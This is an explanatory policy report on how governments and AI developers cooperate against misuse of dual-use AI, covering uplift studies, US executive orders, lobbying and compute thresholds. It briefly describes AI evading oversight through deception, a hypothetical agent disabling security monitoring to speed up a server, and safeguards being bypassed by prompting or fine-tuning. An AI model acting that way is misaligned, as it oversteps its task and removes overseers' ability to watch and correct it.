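# How Governments and AI Developers Can Work Together to Prevent Misuse of Dual-Use AI

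## What dual-use AI is and who the parties are

Dual-use AI is AI that has legitimate uses but can also cause serious harm or serve military ends. The companies that develop it and the governments of the countries where they work both want to keep it away from criminals, terrorists and hostile states while still enjoying its benefits. Neither can do this alone, because developers hold the models and can see what customers do with them, while governments hold most of the secret knowledge about weapons and attackers and are the only ones who can make rules binding. Since 2023, mainly in the United States, the two sides have been working out how to test new models, who should get the most capable ones and what they should warn each other about. They disagree about who decides, who pays, what stays secret and what the state itself may do with the technology.

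### Two senses of "dual use"

In export control, a dual-use item is one with both civilian and military applications. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), gives sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics as examples. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their controls on such goods, uses this definition. Biologists often use the term more broadly, for anything that can do both good and harm. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, gives the example of a US rule on pathogen research. The rule covers work that might affect public health, crops, animals or the environment, whether or not it has military uses.

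AI fits both senses. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) says that people can use AI systems, and the knowledge of how to design them, for civilian or military purposes and, more broadly, for beneficial or harmful ones. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, and its 26 authors came from universities, policy groups and the AI company OpenAI. It argues that AI, like human intelligence, is dual-use because some tasks that need intelligence are benign and others are not. Researchers may therefore be unable to avoid harmful applications just by choosing what to build.

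Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry out a given attack, more often and against more targets. Their main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker studies one victim and writes a message to fool that person. The research and writing take skilled labour, which limits how many victims an attacker can pursue, and automating that labour would remove the limit. They also foresaw new kinds of attack, such as imitating a person's voice. Their first recommendation was that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to prevent malicious uses, and most arrangements that governments and developers have tried since are versions of it.

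Officials ask different questions depending on which sense they use. An export official using the military sense asks what an item is for and who will receive it. Both Wassenaar and the EU's export regulation also exempt software that is "generally available to the public", as CFG notes, an exemption poorly suited to AI models that anyone can download. An official using the wider sense asks what harm a user, who may well be a fellow citizen, could do with the model. European lawmakers avoided the term "dual-use" in the EU AI Act's rules for AI models.

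### One ability, two users

Finding software vulnerabilities is the standard example of dual use in cyber security. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. To find one, a person or a model reads the code, guesses where the programmer's assumptions fail, and tries inputs until something breaks. Defenders and attackers do the same work to find the vulnerability. The defender then has to write a patch and get it onto every machine that runs the program, while the attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

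Brundage and colleagues describe a scenario in which large companies and some governments use AI to improve fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program odd inputs to see what crashes it, and make their systems safer as a result. A year or two later, criminal gangs use the same methods to build ransomware, which mostly fails against fully patched computers but succeeds against older phones and household devices. The tool is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on who has it first and how quickly everyone else installs the patches.

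Troubleshooting is a good example of dual use in biology. Laboratory work with viruses often fails for reasons that no textbook mentions, and a specialist who can diagnose the failure can greatly help a team developing a vaccine. The same advice would help someone who wanted to grow a dangerous virus, because many of the same things go wrong. AI models give this advice well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of practical virology problems on which the leading model of 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities. A short head start helps defenders less in biology than in software, because biology has no equivalent of a patch that reaches millions of machines overnight.

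### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The US government made its best-known attempt to define dual-use AI in law in October 2023, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Under section 3(k), a "dual-use foundation model" had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means without people labelling each example. It also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and be useful across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it had to perform at a high level, or be a model that "could be easily modified" to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, public health or safety.

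The drafters gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, against many kinds of target;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. That makes sense because people can sometimes bypass safeguards with prompts or, with an open-weight model, remove them through further training. The size condition is harder to defend, because it would have excluded a small model with a dangerous speciality. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, observed that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly, without any minimum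 number of parameters, and that not every foundation model has dual-use abilities.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and the definition has had no legal force since. Executive Order 14409, which he signed in June 2026, singles out models by their cyber abilities alone.

### Misuse, accidents and models acting on their own

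Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm. A fraudster who has a model write convincing fake letters from a bank is misusing it. If a model misses a tumour on an X-ray, that is an accident, since nobody wanted the result. A model can also act against the intent of both its developer and its user. For example, an AI agent asked to speed up a server might switch off the security monitoring because it was slowing the server down.

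The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency, uses much the same categories. In NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions appear separately from cyberattacks on the AI systems themselves. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence". The US government has adopted the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts find it more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.)

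The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Checking customers' identities can help with the fraudster but not with the X-ray case. The categories also overlap. A thief who steals a model, for example, has attacked an AI system and may go on to misuse it. The 2023 definition mixed the categories too, since it included weapons and cyberattacks, which are misuse, along with evading human control, which a model does itself.

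What counts as harm depends on point of view, and Brundage and colleagues measured it from the victim's. By that standard, a spy agency that uses AI to break into a foreign ministry is misusing AI, though its own government would call the operation legitimate. Developers that sell to governments have to take a position on such cases, and they cannot rely on the definition of misuse to decide them.

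### Uplift

A model that only repeats information found in any library adds little danger. Officials and developers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do. If a share *p₁* of people succeed at a task with the model and a share *p₀* succeed without it, uplift is the difference *p₁ − p₀* or the ratio *p₁ / p₀*. The ratio alone can mislead because a fourfold gain can mean a rise from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%, which are very different levels of danger.

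Zhang and colleagues compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores, the novices with AI outscored the experts. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't make full use of the models. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

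The results are different for hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants tried the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Only 4 of 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of steps, compared with 5 of 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

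Too few people finished for the trial to detect a modest effect, but there were hints of one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69% of it succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the AI group's success rate was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Taken together, the two studies most likely show that the models of mid-2025 supplied much of the knowledge a novice lacks but little of the manual skill. Models have improved a great deal since, so the numbers are probably out of date, but the gap between answering questions and doing the work is still a good reason to test both.

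Uplift is a neutral term that also applies to ordinary engineering. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave participants eight hours to make AI training code run faster. Those with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR's baseline was an earlier model, while the biologists' was the internet. A developer can therefore correctly report a small uplift over last year's model and a large one over a search engine. The internet baseline is also becoming artificial, since Zhang and colleagues had to make their control group turn off the AI summaries in Google's results.

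These choices have begun to matter for policy. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes uplift trials as a growing influence on decisions about AI. In November 2026 the US government agency NIST published draft guidance on running them, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and invited comments until 22 February 2027.

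### Who the parties are

Developers have the most direct control. They decide whether to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards, and they can watch for suspicious use and close accounts. They give up most of that control if they publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download.

A developer can decide a lot by itself, as OpenAI showed in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. No law required OpenAI to delay the release, but in February it published only a small version. It published larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought OpenAI was too cautious, and GPT-2 was weak by today's standards. But the staged release put into practice the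 idea of assessing the risks of AI research before publishing it, which Brundage and colleagues had listed for study a year earlier.

Developers' main contact in the US government is CAISSI, the testing body inside NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which makes it something of an advocate for the firms whose models it tests. CAISSI can test open-weight models without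 anyone's agreement, and NIST lists assessments of several from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, leads the work on classified tests of models' cyber abilities under the June 2026 order. It also spies on foreign networks, so it has its own use for the abilities it measures. The cyber defence agency, CISA, protects civilian systems. It can issue directives that civilian federal agencies must obey, and it offers tools and services to states, local authorities and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

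Export control offices can block exports of dual-use technology. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse a licence, and a company that exports a controlled item without one breaks the law. The US has used these powers since October 2022 to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions in 2023. Chips are easier to control this way than models because officials can trace a physical object far more easily than a file.

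The British government set up UK AISI in 2023 as a research and testing body without regulatory powers. It relies largely on the access developers grant it, and it has run joint tests with CAISI. Both belong to a ten-member network that also includes the EU, Japan and Kenya. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first shared guidance on evaluating models, as described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The EU AI Office, by contrast, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, which allows the European Commission to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them.

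Expertise and legal power therefore largely belong to different bodies. CAISI, the NSA and UK AISI know most about what models can do, but they depend heavily on developers' consent to test them before release. The US government can still put pressure on developers. CRS mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities in the same period that it was asking developers to volunteer for testing.

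The balance between voluntary cooperation by AI developers and government compulsion has shifted several times since 2018. The latest change came in October 2026, when President Trump announced a task force on AI the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | Publication of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* |
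| February to November 2019 | OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 |
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments by leading developers at the White House |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409, with voluntary government review of new models |
| September 2026 | Accord on frontier AI |
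| October 2026 | President Trump's announcement of the "Super Intelligence Force" |

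## Working out what governments and developers each want

Anyone designing an arrangement between governments and developers should distinguish the interests the two share from those that conflict, because shared interests require only coordination, while conflicting ones require a bargain in which somebody gives something up.

### What both sides want

Governments and developers both want to avoid a disaster. The government would have to deal with the victims, and the developer of the model involved could expect lawsuits, lost customers and new laws written in anger. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that if a publicly released model starts exploiting unknown software flaws on a large scale, a White House under heavy pressure will improvise rules and go too far. In their view, resisting modest rules now will lead to harsher ones later. This is a forecast,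 and early rules might not prevent a panic, but officials who already had a working procedure would at least have an alternative to a ban.

Preventing the theft of model weights is the least complicated interest that governments and developers share. A developer whose weights are stolen loses a very expensive asset and most of its control over who uses it. If the thief is a foreign state, the government loses whatever technical lead the model gave the country. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the federal requirements the company supports include stronger cyber security.

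Both sides also want defenders to have powerful tools before attackers do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes a "defenders window", a limited period when the best models can help secure important systems before similar abilities spread. President Trump's order of June 2026 rests on the same idea. According to a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, it directs CISA to help get cyber tools to state and local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities. Those tools include "covered frontier models", the order's term for models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must also set up a voluntary clearinghouse with industry to find flaws and distribute patches. Developers gain customers from this and some protection from the charge that their models mainly help criminals.

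Predictable rules would also help everyone. A developer sells the same model in every US state and would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and federal security officials have similar reasons to want a national standard. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that large companies and infrastructure operators may put off using new models if they can't tell how risky those models are. But the industry disagrees about what a national law should require. Some want a light federal law that overrides stricter state laws, while OpenAI wants a demanding one. Lehane says the company will keep supporting state laws until Congress passes such a law.

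The government's secret knowledge of attackers and the developers' knowledge of their models are most useful together. Testers may check for attacks that nobody is planning if they lack the government's intelligence, and may underrate the model if they lack the developer's help. This has been a problem at CAISI, whose experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cyber skills found elsewhere in the government, as *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) notes.

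### Two firms and a safeguard

Firms that share an interest in safety may still fail to act on it. Suppose two firms sell similar models. A misuse event would cost each firm 50 and the public 500. The chance of an event is 20% if neither firm adopts a certain safeguard, 12% if one does and 4% if both do. The safeguard costs a firm 3. A firm that adopts it alone also loses 4 in sales to its rival, perhaps because its model refuses more requests.

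If neither firm adopts the safeguard, each has an expected loss of 10 (20% of 50). If both adopt it, each has an expected loss of 2 (4% of 50) and spends 3 on the safeguard, for a total of 5. If only one adopts it, that firm loses 6 from the remaining risk, 3 on the safeguard and 4 in sales, for a total of 13. The other firm also loses 6 from the risk but gains 4 in sales, so its net loss is 2.

| Payoffs (firm A, firm B) | B adopts | B does not adopt |
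|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | −5, −5 | −13, −2 |
| **A does not adopt** | −2, −13 | −10, −10 |

Each firm does better by not adopting, whatever its rival does. It loses 10 rather than 13 if the rival doesn't adopt, and 2 rather than 5 if the rival does. So neither adopts and each loses 10, although each would lose only 5 if both adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A rule requiring both firms to adopt would save each of them 5 and reduce the public's expected loss from 100 to 20.

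The shift in sales causes the whole problem. Without it, a lone adopter would lose 9 rather than 10, so each firm would adopt the safeguard without a rule requiring it.

Suppose a further safeguard would cut the risk from 4% to 2% and cost each firm 2. It would save each firm only 1, so both would oppose it and have good reason to lobby against it, even if the rule also bound their rival. The safeguard would still be worth having, because it would also save the public 10, bringing the total savings to 12 against a total cost of 4. The government could pay each firm a little more than 1 to adopt it, or make each firm liable for more than 50 of the public's 500 loss, which would raise each firm's saving above the cost of 2.

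The firms support the first rule because they expect an event to cost them 50 each. If they expected it to cost them less than 18.75 each, they would oppose that rule as well. Real firms have no agreed figures like these, and they differ in their customers, finances and views of the risk, so they probably don't all want the same rules.

### Where their interests conflict

Governments and developers conflict most visibly over delay. A developer earns nothing from a model it has not released, and a rival may release one first, while officials want time to fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit. A draft order of May 2026 would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials pushed for 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but accept that a 90-day wait is a real drawback in a fast-moving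 race. They also doubt that CAISI has the resources to review every model in time, because developers had recently released six models in three months.

The two sides want to keep different things secret. Officials have a good reason to hide the questions in the NSA's classified tests, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. Hiding the threshold for covered models is harder to justify, because most researchers at AI companies lack security clearances and so cannot know whether the June order will apply to the model they are building. Developers want to protect their training methods and may prefer to keep embarrassing incidents quiet. They also worry about being unable to share a model with others. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) asked whether giving Washington early access would stop companies from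 letting allied governments run their own safety tests on the same model.

The June order does not fully settle who pays for testing and patching. The White House budget office must work out whether any federal grants could support the search for vulnerabilities. As in the two-firm example, there is a case for public money when most of the benefit goes to the public.

The parties also disagree about who should pay when something goes wrong. Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but exposes the company to claims it can't easily predict. Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose main donors include AI investors, wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules on liability and consumer protection, according to Citation Needed's campaign-finance tracker page, *Leading the Future*.

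Open release creates a conflict between a government's wish to be able to withdraw a dangerous model and the commercial and scientific value of models that anyone can run. OpenAI sells access to its leading models, but Lehane opposes using safety rules to restrict open-weight models in general.

The hardest question is who has the final say. The director of the NSA decides which models the June order covers, and the government and the developer together choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. Before the order, the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had itself restricted because of the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and UK AISI, but Kahn reports that the government did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded its access programme.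 Anthropic could therefore object to unequal treatment even if it accepted the government's right to intervene. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models also concerned who has the final say.

### The signing abandoned in May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cyber security the following afternoon. The White House called off the event about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on flights.

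Most of the draft consisted of instructions for federal agencies to secure their own systems. Developers could choose whether to submit models for review, and it expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. Frazier and Rozenshtein call it about as modest a step on frontier AI as the federal government could put in writing.

A few well-connected people opposed the order. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, called the president that morning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licence in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Kahn adds that Sacks had attended official briefings on the order earlier that week and had reportedly said he would not oppose it.

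Twelve days later Trump signed nearly the same text without a ceremony. The new version shortened the review period and gave the Commerce Secretary a formal role in the consultations. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House insisted it was not overseeing all new models. Observers disagreed about who had won. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) described a fundamental change from the previous hands-off approach. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered the shorter review a minor win for the industry, but thought that Sacks had "lost the war" because the rest of the text had survived.

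The episode divided developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, while the heads of Meta and xAI lobbied against it. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems to mind a pledge written by the industry much less than a review run by the government. The idea for the September accord on frontier AI came out of a conversation involving him, according to Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, and he reportedly went on to draft it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign the accord, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*.

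OpenAI's position has also changed. It backed voluntary vetting in May, published a blueprint for federal rules in June, and by September was asking Congress for mandatory requirements. Lehane says that because of a recent jump in AI abilities, OpenAI now supports some state bills it had declined to endorse.

The government was no more united. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep its lead in testing models, and the intelligence agencies wanted the job themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was running much of the response to Mythos, and the draft gave the Treasury the leading role in the clearinghouse. An industry source told Axios it was unclear what expertise the department had in software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The White House chief of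 staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

Trump's supporters disagreed as well. In the week of the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of the president urged him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. A Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters found that 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

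These divisions have outlasted the order. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, the administration later circulated a draft that would have created a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, and that effort stalled too. A developer that reaches an understanding with one agency cannot be sure the rest of the government agrees. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that stable policy will have to come from Congress.

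### Do large developers want rules to keep rivals out?

A common objection is that large developers support regulation because it hurts smaller competitors more. An annual audit costing $10 million would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could put a start-up out of business. Using regulation to keep out competitors is one form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends public rules to its own advantage.

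Developers that favour more regulation certainly spend money on influence. Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, with export controls, cyber security and AI safety standards among its main subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Critics have suggested that the company promotes policies that would benefit its own business, as Citation Needed's *Networks* notes. But older technology companies spend much more. The campaign group Issue One compiled these figures for April to June 2026:

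| Company | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Meta, whose chief executive helped to stop the May signing, spent the most on lobbying. It led the large technology companies again in the third quarter, with $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These totals cover all the companies' lobbying in Washington, so they overstate what Meta and Alphabet spend on AI rules. But the AI specialists OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

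Election spending shows more clearly what the donors want. Most of it goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation, and its largest donors include Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, Public First Action, on condition that none of it goes to elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Public First Action said in June that it had raised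 more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

By late June, groups that favour safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, compared with $22 million from groups that call themselves pro-innovation, Fortune (2026) reported. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that is not true of the elections. Some companies also have their own operations. Meta, for example, set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites *The New York Times*.

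The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI. In a congressional primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, was funding Leading the Future. Although Brockman gave as an individual, other parties to a negotiation can reasonably ask which position to believe.

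The spending seems to have achieved little. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost, whichever network had supported them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Just after the elections, the White House cancelled a technology panel that included Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). Money can still buy access or discourage politicians from proposing rules, and election results would not show either.

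All this looks more like a split industry than a united one seeking protection from newcomers. OpenAI's proposed terms also count against that objection, because the rules would fall on the companies asking for them. Lehane wants federal safety requirements to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and to exempt start-ups and small developers.

The reply does not remove every worry. A growing company would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. Established developers might also help write tests that suit their own models, or gain from a government's choice of trusted partners. The two-firm example points to a different danger, that firms will campaign for the first safeguard, take credit for it and resist the second. Such weak rules would not keep any firm out of the market, but they would still leave the public worse off. It is therefore more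 useful to ask whom a rule binds, who writes the tests and who can tighten them later than to guess at its supporters' motives.

### Do safety rules lose the race with China?

Trump cited China as his main reason for abandoning the May signing. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Sacks holds a stronger version of this view. He believes that the United States is in a race that may decide its future and that regulation will make it fall behind.

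This argument counts against a particular rule only if the rule slows American developers noticeably, the delay helps Chinese ones, and the resulting harm outweighs the misuse that the rule prevents. With 90-day reviews and a new model every few weeks, several models could be waiting at once. A 30-day review is much less of a burden, and Sacks himself said that it would let developers take part without delaying new releases. The argument is stronger against rules that limit training, since a review before release need not stop a developer from training its next model or using the new one in its own research.

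Some safety rules help a country stay ahead in AI. A rival that steals a model benefits from research it did not pay for, so rules that make theft harder protect the lead. Lehane argues more broadly that technical superiority will matter little if people and governments do not trust American AI enough to use it. OpenAI, where Lehane works, has an interest in wide adoption, and trust would not make up for a much worse model. Still, a country gains little economically or militarily from models that its hospitals, banks and agencies are afraid to use.

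Suppose that in the two-firm example the rule binds both domestic firms but not a foreign competitor, which takes 4 in sales from each of them. If the risk still falls to 4%, each domestic firm loses 9, slightly less than the 10 it would lose without the rule. But the foreign firm's model has no safeguard, so the risk will probably fall less. If the risk stays above 6%, the domestic firms are worse off with the rule than without it. At 10%, each loses 12 and has a fair complaint, even though the public's expected loss from misuse has halved from 100 to 50. To justify dropping the rule at that point, its opponents would have to show that the domestic firms' weaker competitive position costs the country more than the 50 the rule saves, or that the government could not reduce the damage with a shorter review, a subsidy or an agreement with the other country.

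## Deciding which models the rules cover

In the two-firm example, everyone knew which firms the rule bound. Drafters have to settle that first, and a poorly defined rule can miss a dangerous model or burden a harmless one. Lawmakers have used four kinds of test: how much computing power went into training a model, what the model can do, how big the company is, and what the product is for. The main laws combine these tests in different ways.

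| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Capability | The Commission can add models below the line | Not used to set scope | Not used to set scope |
| Company size | No revenue test, though a model's reach can count | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Intended use | Separate rules for "high-risk" systems | Not used | Not used |

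The EU figure comes from the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, so the 2026 amendments did not change the figure. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives California's compute figure. New York's 2026 amendment, whose text comes from the New York State Senate, replaces the definitions in the original act and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

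### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Developers calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by the maximum speed of each, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would pass the EU's threshold after 29 days and the American one after 289. California and New York also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages in which a developer trains the model further on particular tasks.

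The main advantage of using compute to decide which models are covered is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The EU relies on this in requiring a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

It is hard to check how much compute was used to train a model, because the developer holds the records. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every job their chips run. They think the basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about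 6%. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI research, but a regulator enforcing a compute threshold would need many of the same records.

A developer can stay under a compute threshold by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, as JD Supra describes, but the amended definitions leave them out. A developer can also stay under the threshold by starting from someone else's open-weight model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts nearly everyone who adapts a model for ordinary business, but it also exempts those who remove a model's safeguards, which takes far less compute.

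The test also burdens developers whose models use a lot of compute without being especially capable. They can ask the Commission to release them from the extra duties by showing that their model does not match the most advanced ones. Even developers with a good case must comply until the Commission tells them it agrees.

### How a compute threshold ages

Suppose algorithms become six times more efficient each year. A result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. New York's law takes effect fifteen months after California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. By then, a developer would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that had just crossed the 10²⁶ threshold in September 2025, and neither law would cover the new model.

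The true rate is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

| Years later | Operations needed, at 6 times a year | At 1.9 times a year |
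|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

The slower rate is probably too low for the largest developers. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model and left out reinforcement learning. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more in bigger training runs. But even at 1.9 times a year, the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold in under four years.

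Anthropic's figures suggest that the American threshold is already out of date. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the count includes reinforcement learning, so these models fall below the threshold even under the broad American definition.

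The state laws may still cover Anthropic, because training even one model above the threshold makes a company a "frontier developer", and Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic has trained one. But New York requires developers to publish a report with a new release only if the released model is itself above the threshold. A leading developer could therefore release one of the world's best models without having to publish that report.

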